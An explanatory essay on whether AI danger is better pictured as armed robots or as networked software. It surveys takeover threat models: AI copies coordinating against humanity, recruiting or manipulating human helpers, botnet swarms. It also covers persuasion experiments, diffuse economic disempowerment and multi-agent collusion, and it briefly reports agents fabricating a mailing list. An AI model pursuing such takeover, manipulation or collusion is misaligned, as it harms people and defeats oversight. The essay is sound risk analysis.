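# Disembodied networks or armed robots: how the danger from AI should be pictured

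## What the two pictures say and where they differ

People who worry that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day harm people on a very large scale disagree about how to picture the danger. One common picture is a machine with a body, usually a humanoid robot, attacking people with a weapon. The other is software on computer networks, which needs no body because it does its damage through data, money and messages. Many people who warn about advanced AI prefer the second picture and treat the first as a film cliché. Some researchers answer that robots and drones are themselves a serious danger, and some writers hold that the films got the essentials right.

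*The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, draws the contrast in its usual form. It criticizes news articles about dangerous AI for typically showing "an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon". It argues that a superhuman AI with misaligned goals (goals its developers or users did not intend) would need "no robotic body, merely an internet connection".

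Publishers still use robots to illustrate the danger from AI. In September 2026 the technology site VentureBeat ran Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) under a picture of a robot staring at knives. The picture doesn't show what Franzen fears, since he worries less about AI wiping out humanity than about people using AI to oppress and kill each other. Six days earlier the news site Axios had run Sabin's *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (2026) under a drawing of mouse cursors breaking out of a birdcage.

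The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which grew out of workshops in 2017 and 2018, offers several reasons why editors keep illustrating AI with robots. People take the human being as their model of anything intelligent, and they imagine machines doing human work. Film and television need bodies to show. News desks, short of time, use stock images, and many in the UK chose the Terminator, the killer cyborg of the 1984 film, for stories on AI safety. These reasons concern storytelling and deadlines, so they explain the choice of image but not whether armed machines are dangerous.

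Some people fear armed machines for reasons that have little to do with the films. "Killer robot" is also a common name for an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) lists work on such weapons by the Red Cross, the United Nations and Human Rights Watch. This meaning is easily confused with the one from the films. Shapshak (2026), in *Should AI be able to give a kill order?*, opens with the Terminator films and then discusses a contract dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over "fully autonomous weapons". Such a weapon might do exactly what its owner wants, which is a different worry from a machine uprising.

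### Three questions inside one contrast

The pictures of the armed robot and the networked software differ in several ways at once, so when someone prefers one, it is hard to tell what they are claiming. At least three questions need separate answers.

The two pictures differ on whether the danger has a body. Embodied AI, or physical AI, acts directly on the physical world through hardware it controls, such as robots, drones and vehicles. This hardware acts through actuators, devices that turn a signal into movement or force. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) use a narrower definition that also requires the system to learn through perception and action. They admit that the term is partly marketing, used to set recent products apart from older robotics.

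Disembodied AI runs on physical computers but acts only through data and messages. It can still have far-reaching effects. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes an AI with every interface available to a person working from a computer. It can give people directions, order materials and direct experiments. Other people then do the physical work.

The distinction depends entirely on the word "directly", and some cases are hard to classify. The title of a forum post, *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, expresses the preference for networks by contrasting a computer worm with the AI in the Terminator films. But Stuxnet wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran, without a robot, by taking over the equipment that set their speed. An AI that did the same would arguably have a body for as long as it controlled that equipment.

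The danger could come from a single agent, a multi-agent system or a diffuse process. An agent is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Having a goal need not imply feelings or awareness. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of a heat-seeking missile, whose behaviour is easiest to explain as a goal of hitting its target. A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents that affect one another, whether or not they share an owner or goal. A diffuse process is a harmful trend that many systems and institutions produce together, with no single agent directing it. For example, if thousands of trading programs each sell when prices fall, together they can drive a market down even though no program has a crash as its goal.

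Having a body and being an agent are independent of each other. Perlo and colleagues draw them as two overlapping circles, with embodied AI in the overlap. The overlap excludes many factory robots, which have very little autonomy, and many AI agents, which have no body.

The word "distributed" causes much of the confusion. A distributed system spreads its computation over many connected machines, so that the loss of one need not stop the whole. Such a system can have bodies, as when a fleet of drones shares its computing, and a disembodied system can run on a single machine. Among the bodiless AIs in fiction that the Royal Society lists, the one in E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" is distributed, but the one in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon is a Harsh Mistress* runs on a single mainframe. Amodei's favourite metaphor, which Quartz counted twelve times in one essay, is a "country of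 geniuses in a datacenter". It describes millions of AI systems that have no bodies and, if the phrase is taken literally, are all in one place.

The last question is whether the danger works by force or by money, code and persuasion. Some of the examples below show that the answer doesn't follow from whether the AI has a body, though people often assume it does.

### Placing examples

The questions about bodies and agents give a small table.

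| | Embodied | Disembodied |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | One armed humanoid; a drone swarm under one controller | One AI working online like a remote employee |
| **Several agents** | Rival armies' autonomous weapons | One model running as many copies |
| **No agent directing the harm** | Robots in a jam that run people over | A market of interacting programs |

Some of these placements are less certain than they look in the grid. The drone swarm counts as one agent if the controller makes all the choices and the drones only fly. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in January that Amodei has imagined millions or billions of armed drones under the local control of powerful AI, with a still more powerful AI coordinating them across the world. Each of those drones makes its own choices, so that swarm belongs one row down.

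The many copies of an AI could also be pictured as a single agent. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, starts from a rough estimate that the developer of the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year on the computing power used to train it. Karnofsky then supposes that the copies coordinate against humanity. If they shared a goal completely, they could be called an army or a single agent with little difference in meaning. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet* quotes Amodei's description of an incident in the summer of 2026, in which a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, acted as "a fanatically devoted collective". That description is also ambiguous, since "swarm" suggests many agents and "collective" suggests one.

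The example of robots in a jam comes from Perlo and colleagues, who imagine a group of machines physically stuck and running over people as they try to get free. It belongs in the bottom row because no agent directs the harm, although "diffuse process" fits it only loosely, since it is an accident rather than a trend. The example is also a reason not to assume that emergent trouble happens only in software.

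The table leaves out the means of harm because they don't match its columns. Karnofsky's AIs begin without bodies. They make money, break into computers and recruit human allies, then use those resources to build or seize robots, drones and other military equipment. By "defeat" he means that people could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. So a standard account of disembodied AI ends in physical force. Perlo and colleagues, by contrast, worry that a household robot, which has a body, might do harm through speech by feeding its owner propaganda.

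### Skynet as a test

Skynet in *The Terminator* is a computer network, though it ought to be the easy case for the armed-robot picture. A soldier from the future describes it as defence computers, "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all", which came to see all people as a threat. The forum writer skluug, who argues that the film is a fair guide to the real worry, quotes these lines at length.

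Skynet, the network, hardly ever appears on screen. It starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors with flying machines, tanks and humanoid Terminators. Most of the film follows one Terminator, played by Arnold Schwarzenegger, and that is the one newspapers show. In *Terminator 2* Skynet fires its missiles at Russia because Russia will fire back at the United States, so some of the killing depends on human decisions. In *Terminator 3* Skynet is software on thousands of servers, with no central core that the heroes could destroy.

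By the definitions above, Skynet is a single agent, though a distributed one by the third film, and it is embodied in the sense that it controls hardware. It works mostly by force and a little by provoking people. That puts it in the top left cell of the table with the lone humanoid, so the cell groups quite different threats. A lone armed robot carries its decision-making inside its own body, so destroying the body ends the threat. Skynet survives the destruction of a Terminator, but if somebody cut it off from its missiles and machines, it would be a program that could hurt people only through other people or other machines. Skynet combines a network that gives orders with machines that carry them out, and each picture shows only one of these.

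Amodei's coordinated drones, like Skynet, combine a network with armed machines. Journalists mix the two pictures too. When Amodei warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers controlled by one operator), the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* used *The Terminator* and *Dune* to explain the danger of AI.

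### Who holds what

Once these questions are separated, the debate no longer looks like two camps. The Future of Life Institute holds that intelligence is enough to make an AI dangerous, since a superhuman AI could pay or manipulate people to do its physical work. A 2017 World Economic Forum article acknowledges that business leaders are alarmed about killer robots but identifies complex systems as the bigger threat, because they can behave far less predictably than their parts. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier similarly foresees AI systems hacking other AI systems, with people as collateral damage, though he allows that this may be "a bit of hyperbole".

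Perlo and colleagues say that the risks of embodied AI are critically understudied and that existing rules are insufficient. They also acknowledge that many of these risks extend those of disembodied AI.

Sceptics of a takeover, in which AI systems gain irreversible power over humanity, point to the hardware that the software needs to run. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* says that AI depends on electricity, cooling, chips and technicians. The newsletter Understanding AI adds that few if any robots can repair power lines or replace failing servers.

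skluug defends the comparison to the film, while Matthew Butterick, in *Domination*, uses the name "Skynet fallacy" for the idea that an autonomous AI would use its resources on humanoid soldiers when other methods take fewer resources. The two may disagree less than they seem to, because Butterick objects to the soldiers, while skluug's argument depends only on an AI that is more powerful than people and does not share their goals. Amodei has warned about both drones and botnets within a single year.

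### More accurate, or better for the audience

A framing is the picture or wording someone uses to present a risk. People who say the danger is "better framed" as a network, or as a robot, may mean that their picture shows more accurately how the harm would happen. Or they may mean that it has better effects on its audience, such as leading people to take the risk more seriously or ask for more sensible rules.

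In the dispute over film comparisons, speakers often move from whether a film is accurate to how it affects audiences without noticing the change. In a 2021 podcast that skluug quotes, the journalist Kelsey Piper says that AI risk does not look much like *Terminator*, then says that such films have damaged work on the risk because audiences find the story ridiculous. The second claim could be true even if the film were a perfect forecast. skluug holds that a speaker in good faith should care first whether the message is true.

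Claims about the pictures' accuracy and claims about their effects need different evidence. Engineering, military practice and real incidents bear on accuracy. Learning about effects requires studying audiences, and there is a little research of that kind. Nextgov's *People Are Scared of Artificial Intelligence For All the Wrong Reasons* (2017) reported a Royal Society survey of the British public in which participants tended to see more risk in applications with a robot body, such as home robots and self-driving cars, because they feared physical harm. This suggests that a body raises alarm. It doesn't show that the alarm was mistaken, since self-driving cars can injure people, or whether pictures in the press had caused it.

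A picture can also do well on only one of the two tests. The Royal Society warns that too much attention to humanoid robots could distract from existing problems, such as privacy, biased decisions and the robustness of digital infrastructure. But in its case study of nuclear power, some workshop participants thought frightening visions had partly helped, because they led people in the field to build safety into their working culture.

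Accurate statements can also mislead. Butterick quotes a US congressman who defended light regulation on the grounds that AI's possible harms do not include "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world". Many of the people most worried about AI would agree with this, read literally. But a listener could easily take it to mean that no takeover of any kind is possible, and the congressman gave no argument for that.

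## The case that a dangerous AI needs only a network connection

The argument that a dangerous AI could manage without a body of its own runs roughly as follows.

1. At some point an AI system will outdo people at planning, breaking into computers, earning money and persuading.
2. A system with those abilities could get people, and machines that already exist, to do physical work for it.
3. A network connection is enough to reach those people and machines.
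4. So the system would need no body of its own.

The argument assumes an AI with harmful goals and concerns only the means open to it. It does not imply that an AI would have such goals, or that robots are harmless. Human helpers and hijacked machines would still carry out plenty of physical action for the AI.

Few people dispute the premise about access, since many people already earn money and hire and manage others online. The premises about ability and about getting others to act need more support.

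### Hired hands

The Future of Life Institute says that a superhuman AI with an internet connection might outsmart financial markets, out-invent human researchers, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people cannot understand. None of this requires a body, but someone would have to build the weapons. The Institute thinks the AI could hire or manipulate people to do such work, and that they might not realize they were working for an AI.

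It supports this with a comparison to tigers, which people control by being smarter rather than stronger. The comparison seems weaker than the claim about hired help. People control tigers with guns, fences and cages. Intelligence explains why people have these tools, but they also needed hands to make them. An AI without hands would need others to do its physical work, so the comparison works only if the claim about hired help is true.

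The Institute was reasoning about an imagined system. Its text cites a 2015 poll in which AI researchers' median guess for human-level AI was 2045. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would kill everyone, can point to existing systems. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, they argue that an AI isn't really trapped on its owner's servers as long as it can interact with users. It could get their help by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or just by asking. They compare it to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. But a crime boss usually builds the organization before going to prison and has associates outside who can punish disloyalty, so the comparison is a better guide to how an AI might keep helpers than to how it would find the first ones.

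When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that tended to flatter people, many users were loyal enough to demand it back. Yudkowsky and Soares include this among their real cases and ask readers to imagine what a clever AI could achieve if it set out to win supporters.

They also mention two occasions on which AI models brought groups of people together. In one, hundreds of people turned up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. They say the model wasn't trying to gather a crowd, so the case mainly shows that people act on false information, which a human could also have spread by mistake.

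In the other case, four AI agents organized a storytelling evening in San Francisco in June 2025. They belonged to AI Village, a project that gives agents their own computers and internet access and lets the public watch and chat with them. AI Digest, which runs the project, reports in its *Season 2 Recap* that the agents hoped for 100 guests and got 23. They needed a lot of help. Over 26 days they sent eight emails to venues. One agent invented a budget and later a mailing list of 93 people, and all four spent four days looking for the list, although several people told them it had never existed. AI Digest eventually told them to give up on a venue and pick a park. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, the human host, Schiavo, recalls going to the park without confirmation and bringing her own satellite internet link. The agents sent her the slides with the story about twenty minutes before she was due to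 start.

AI Village tried again in June 2026 with newer models, and this time the agents had a $1,000 budget and a week of Schiavo's help. According to AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), more than 70 people signed up and 15 came, though an AI model wrote that summary and it may contain errors.

So software can get a few people to a place at a given time. But these agents depended on people who wanted them to succeed, and the guests were presumably curious to see an event that AI had organized. A system with harmful goals could count on that goodwill only if it hid those goals. However, these agents were far less capable than the superhuman planner in the argument, so their clumsiness is only weak evidence against the argument.

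### The cost of building soldiers

Butterick objects that an AI would have methods that take fewer resources than humanoid soldiers, and his objection is stronger if the AI can hire people. If an AI needed something from the physical world, such as a working power grid, he expects it would use people to get it. People are plentiful, and he thinks the internet's business model already consists of manipulating them with algorithms.

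In his "Skynet fallacy", he also argues that the AIs in films are inherently unlikely because filmmakers choose what is interesting to watch. This goes a bit too far, because if filmmakers choose scenes for reasons unrelated to likelihood, a film is no evidence either way. Submarines and flights to the Moon made good fiction before either existed.

Butterick's point about cost is stronger, but it applies mainly to an AI that manufactures its own soldiers. Building an army from nothing would be expensive. Taking over robots that someone else has already built might not be, and Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that companies could simply put their AIs in charge of fleets of robots.

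He finds HAL 9000 in *2001: A Space Odyssey* the most believable fictional AI. HAL cannot move about, so it works through the ship's systems and by persuading the astronauts, and it therefore has to stay credible with them. It loses that credibility, and the last surviving astronaut shuts it down.

Unlike the Future of Life Institute, Butterick imagines a dominating AI as "brutally stupid", closer to an advertising network that has gone wrong. If he is right, the premise about superhuman ability is stronger than the conclusion requires.

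### Influence at a scale nobody can review

In *A rant against robots*, a forum post, Lê Nguyên Hoang suggests saying "algorithms" instead of "AI", because "AI" makes people think of robots. He argues that power now lies mostly in information, because nearly all jobs consist of collecting, storing, processing or sending it, and someone who sends the right information to the right people can start a revolution. He says YouTube's recommendation system has arguably become the biggest opinion-maker in the world. He also says that an algorithm that could get a 3D printer to make killer drones would be much more dangerous than any one of the drones.

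Hoang's other point is that YouTube is so large that only other algorithms can oversee it. His figures are several years old, but they are good enough for a rough calculation. He says users upload 500 hours of video every minute. Keeping up with that would take 30,000 people watching at every moment, and a very large company could hire that many. Recommendations are harder to check. If YouTube made a million a minute and a person needed ten seconds to check each one, about 170,000 people would have to be checking at every moment, and Hoang speaks of millions a minute. A person checking a single recommendation would also learn very little, because any harm lies in the pattern across billions of them. People could still check samples, as auditors do, but they would tend to miss faults that are rare or affect only a few users.

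Hoang's example of a recommendation system is good evidence that information can move whole societies, but much weaker evidence that an AI could direct people to act on its behalf. A recommendation system shifts what a huge number of people watch, and its owner chooses what it should maximize. Getting one particular person to rent a building or sign a contract would take a kind of control that Hoang doesn't establish.

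A different objection, from a commenter under the post, was that human intelligence may grow out of learning to control a body, so an AI without senses and limbs would need far more knowledge built in from the start. Another commenter doubted that a body matters much for modelling the world and planning. Language models have since learned a great deal from text alone, which supports the second view. Even if the first commenter is right about how an AI becomes capable, an AI that had learned in a robot's body could still do its damage online.

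### Counting the copies

Karnofsky estimates on Cold Takes that there could be several hundred million copies of an AI. His argument needs a weaker assumption about ability, since each copy only has to match a person working remotely. The estimate is so high because developing an AI model takes far more computation than running one copy.

Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication) and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computation used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is roughly 300 million years, or 300 million copies for a year each. By his count, that many copies would be over 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

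The number of copies that could run at once depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the machines used for training could run about 300 million copies. If the same training took only three months, the machines must be four times as fast, so they could run more than a billion.

Karnofsky takes his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, using assumptions under which human-level AI arrives around 2036. He assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in the report's central estimate, but says that using central estimates throughout would make the number of copies larger. He also says that the report is meant to set bounds, and that he treats it as a literal prediction only to have something concrete to work with.

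The number of copies depends on how much computing power training takes compared with running each copy. If running a copy took ten times as much and training took the same, 300 million copies would become 30 million. This could well happen, since developers now get better results by letting models compute for longer on each task.

Other estimates vary. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025), published by the research group Epoch AI, is based on the computing power OpenAI already had. It compares the amount of text OpenAI's models process in a day with the amount a person effectively processes while reading, thinking and writing. The body of the paper gives a figure of about 7 million digital workers and the summary gives tens of millions, but only for a narrow set of tasks. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company will be able to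 run about a million superintelligent copies by the end of 2027, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. *Counting AGIs* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's guess of perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents". These figures measure different things, and all except the one for OpenAI are forecasts. Still, they all imply that a developer with a human-level AI would have millions of workers.

Large numbers of copies are a danger to people only if the copies work together against them. Karnofsky assumes that they do and leaves the reasons for other essays. When critics object that rival AIs would keep one another in check, he replies that this would not help if the AIs cooperated against people. That is true, but it relies on the same assumption. Copies may also share their mistakes, and adding more copies does not help with a mistake that all of them make. The agents in AI Village were different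 models, and all four still went looking for the mailing list that one of them had made up.

### Testing whether AI out-persuades people

Break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are relevant to the premise about hacking, while persuasion has been tested in controlled experiments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four such experiments for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with nearly 19,000 conversations and almost 7,000 people to persuade. In three of the four, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

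The human persuaders lost, including the debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue, got paid for about eight hours of research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | Further shift produced by AI (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
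| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Forty-three of these debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They did slightly better, but the AI still led by about 4 points.

The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to human length and speed, and it then did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, it also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the experiments, the number of claims was closely related to how far people's views moved. The accuracy of the claims made little difference, and participants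 mostly could not judge it.

The AI seems to have won by the amount of information it gave, and the experiments showed no sign of a deeper skill at handling people. That fits Karnofsky's argument, which relies on ordinary abilities at an enormous scale, better than it fits the picture of a superhuman manipulator. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), a summary of earlier work by several of the same researchers, adds that developers can tune small, widely available models to persuade as well as very large ones. The persuasion premise therefore doesn't require superhuman AI.

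In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence compared with the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by about 7 pence. Donating is real behaviour, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is very easy to agree to. The participants were paid volunteers, and the persuaders were strangers to them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people might respond differently face to face or to someone they already trust.

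The experiments also leave out much of what the argument relies on. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. The experiments did not set out to test manipulation, which includes blackmail, fraud and prolonged deception.

### Persuading once and directing for years

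A takeover that relied on human labour would need people to keep working, possibly for years. Changing someone's mind for an afternoon falls far short of that, and the evidence on how long persuasion lasts is mixed.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. It was still larger than the human persuaders' effect, which was no longer detectable. In a new donation decision about four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect.

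AI persuasion looks more durable in studies with shorter follow-ups. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's influence on moral judgements lasted at least two weeks, but the study had only about fifty participants and the result barely reached statistical significance. *Talk2AI* (2026) notes that most persuasion studies measure only the immediate effect of a single exposure.

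These effects all come from one or a few conversations, whereas an AI that wanted to keep a helper could talk to that person every day. Nobody has shown whether repetition would preserve or increase the effect, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this as an open question. An AI with Karnofsky's 300 million copies would have enough time to try this, since there would be one copy for every sixteen or so people of working age.

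Simon thinks it is harder to get someone's attention than to persuade them. He cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with AI and $100 by traditional methods, which is a saving but not a dramatic one. The difficulty of getting attention matters less for a chatbot that people already consult every day. The users who wanted GPT-4o back, for example, had sought it out themselves.

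Averages may also be the wrong thing to measure, because an AI looking for helpers would need a few people to agree to a great deal, whereas an election campaign needs to move many people slightly. Yudkowsky and Soares think a couple of assistants with the right access might be enough. A small average effect is compatible with a strong effect on a few people, but it doesn't show that such people exist. Supporting a policy in a survey is also very different from joining a secret project.

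Perhaps the best reply to the objection is that long cooperation doesn't need lasting persuasion. People stay in jobs for years because of the pay, often without caring much about the company's purpose. An AI would, however, have difficulty becoming an employer in the first place. The agents in AI Village could not open some accounts because they had no phone number or proof of identity. Karnofsky suggests that human allies could rent servers and buy property on an AI's behalf, which would get around such checks, but the AI would have to recruit the first of those allies with no human acting for it.

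## The case that the danger is a process with no single agent

Some researchers think the greater danger is that companies and governments will choose to hand work over to AI, each for sensible reasons, and that the way all these systems and institutions affect one another will cause harm. Unlike the danger in the argument about network access, this one doesn't require an AI to have a harmful goal or to find people to carry it out.

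A process with no single agent is distributed in a stronger sense than a program that runs on a thousand computers. The program can still serve one goal, but in the process the decisions are spread out too, and there may be no goal that describes the whole. *TASRA* (2023), Critch and Russell's classification of large-scale risks from AI, includes a mild example. If a bot advises one person to spend a lunch break in Central Park, that person has a pleasant walk. If a million copies give a million people the same advice, the park becomes very crowded, although each copy's advice would have been fine on its own.

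A crowded park empties without anyone directing it. Anyone who thinks that a process like this could threaten humanity has to explain how it could do enormous harm and why people would not stop it in time.

### The production web

Andrew Critch told the best-known story of this kind in a 2021 forum post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, and he and Stuart Russell retell it in *TASRA*. It goes roughly like this.

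1. Competing companies sell software that advises managers. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them, and it spreads through nearly every industry.
2. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Goods get cheaper, and the average quality of life rises in almost every country.
3. Some companies insist on keeping human workers. Their automated competitors undercut them, and almost every company ends up either fully automated or closed.
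4. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and freight trade with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they need nothing from companies outside the group, which Critch and Russell call a "production web".
5. Regulators and even the companies' own boards lose track of what the companies are doing, because there are few records that a person could read.
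6. By the time people agree that the companies are harming them, they depend on them for basic needs and cannot stop them. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

In the best ending, people manage to shut the web down and then live through decades of hardship, possibly including famine. In the worst, they fight a war against the companies or die out before they can organize a defence. The AI in this story is not disembodied, since it needs factories and robots to use up the farmland.

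Competition prevents any company from holding back. The companies stop looking after people because they form a closed loop, buying from and selling to other automated companies, so they don't need people to be alive and able to pay, as a company that sells to people does.

The last step has less support. Companies that no longer need people might ignore them, and would ruin the farmland only if they kept growing. Critch and Russell suppose that the software learned from imitating human business leaders to pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status. That is plausible, but it makes the story depend on what the systems learned to aim for as well as on how they interact.

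Critch and Russell offer several parallels for an industry that escapes its makers' control. Colonies have grown independent enough to revolt. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else and end up guarding the trees. People built the fossil fuel industry and now find it very hard to regulate. The fossil fuel example is the most useful because it is a modern industry, but its companies have owners and staff who profit from them and lobby on their behalf. It shows people defending an industry, whereas the production web is supposed to keep going after people have lost control of it.

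### Harm when every system does its job

More generally, *TASRA* claims that harm can arise even if every AI system is aligned in the narrow sense of doing what its owner or user wants.

Suppose two rival firms must each decide whether to keep people checking their automated decisions. If both keep the checks, each earns 3. If only one drops them, it works faster and earns 4, while its rival earns 1. If both drop them, each earns 2. Whatever its rival does, a firm earns 1 more by dropping the checks, so an AI adviser that served its owner perfectly would recommend dropping them. If both firms follow that advice, each earns 2 instead of 3, and no person checks either firm's automated decisions.

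These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern of the prisoner's dilemma, and Critch and Russell warn that AI systems serving different people could get stuck in it. Capable advisers might also help the two firms negotiate and enforce an agreement, so better AI would not necessarily make the problem worse. However, two firms can make a deal much more easily than ten thousand can.

The production web is an awkward illustration of this claim. By the end of the story, board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them, which sounds a lot like misalignment. Another story in *TASRA* fits better. Scientists release an algorithm that uses public data to predict whether a person is likely to be arrested within a year. Employers use it to screen applicants, so innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and more of them steal to get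 by. Police use the same algorithm to choose whom to investigate, and they make more arrests among the unemployed. Those arrests become new data, and the algorithm then rates the same people as even more likely to be arrested. The employers and the police get the forecast they asked for, but their use of it helps cause the arrests it predicts.

Critch and Russell sort risks by accountability, asking whose actions led to the harm, whether they acted together and whether they acted deliberately. In five of their six types, someone is clearly responsible for the technology. Its makers may have misjudged how large or how harmful its effects would be, or not cared about the harm, or criminals or states may have turned it into a weapon. Both stories belong to the remaining type, "diffusion of responsibility", which covers harm for which no single institution is primarily responsible.

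### Why institutions look after people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose control without a closed loop of factories. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state.

They begin by asking why institutions serve people at all. People control institutions deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people influence that nobody had to design, since workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

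AI could remove the need that firms and states have for people. If firms replace staff with cheaper software, wages shrink as a share of all income, and ordinary people's spending has less influence on what firms produce. A state that raises most of its money from AI companies has less financial reason to keep its citizens educated and healthy, and if it has automated its police and administration, it also has less reason to fear its citizens. Changes in one area make damage in the others harder to repair, because rich companies can influence laws and AI-made media can influence what voters ask for.

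None of this requires an AI that seeks power. The mechanism also works if people are comfortable at first, and their comfort may make them slower to object.

The argument depends on whether deliberate control would survive once institutions stopped needing people. There is some indirect evidence. Political scientists have long argued that governments funded by oil answer less to their citizens because they don't have to tax them. Norway is the usual counterexample, since it was a strong democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners are also an encouraging case, because they vote and governments go on paying them even though the economy doesn't need their labour. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, and Norway still needs Norwegians to run the country. Nobody has seen a state in which almost no one's work is needed, so these cases suggest that good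 institutions can resist the pressure, but they don't show how much pressure those institutions can withstand.

### How groups of agents fail

The production web and gradual disempowerment describe whole economies. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) study the smaller events that might grow into such trends. They distinguish three ways a group of AI agents can fail.

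- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when two self-driving cars try to avoid each other and swerve to the same side.
- **Conflict:** agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as when rival fishing companies' agents empty a sea that all of them need.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when pricing programs keep prices high together.

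They also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures.

| Risk factor | How it causes trouble |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things, so they misjudge or deceive one another |
| Network effects | A small change in some agents or in their connections alters the whole group's behaviour |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours agents that behave badly |
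| Destabilising dynamics | Agents adapt to one another and set off feedback loops |
| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, so they miss deals that would help everyone |
| Emergent agency | Harmless parts combine into a group with new abilities or goals |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new kinds of attack and new weaknesses |

The list is broad enough to fit almost any group, including human ones. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge this, but they argue that AI systems differ enough from people and companies for the factors to appear in new forms. For example, software agents are easy to copy. They also point out that developers mostly test AI systems one at a time, which would miss failures that appear only when the systems interact.

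### The flash crash of 2010

The US stock market's sudden fall on 6 May 2010 is a good example of destabilising dynamics because regulators later reconstructed it almost second by second. In a joint report that September, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission said that a mutual fund company began at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company had set its program to target 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

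This rule works if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. If 50,000 contracts change hands in a minute instead of 10,000, the program sells about 4,500 in the next minute instead of 900. But high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were buying contracts and quickly reselling them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. Volume was high even though few people wanted to keep the contracts, and the fund's program kept selling in response.

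The contracts lost more than 5% of their value in under five minutes. The fall spread to individual shares, a few of which sold for a penny. Critch and Russell put the total loss at over $1 trillion. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. Their price steadied and then recovered. The stock exchanges later cancelled the most absurd trades.

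This was probably a conflict in Hammond and colleagues' terms, though nobody was fighting. Each firm was protecting its own money, and nearly all would have preferred an orderly market. The programs were very simple by today's standards, so a process like this doesn't need intelligent parts.

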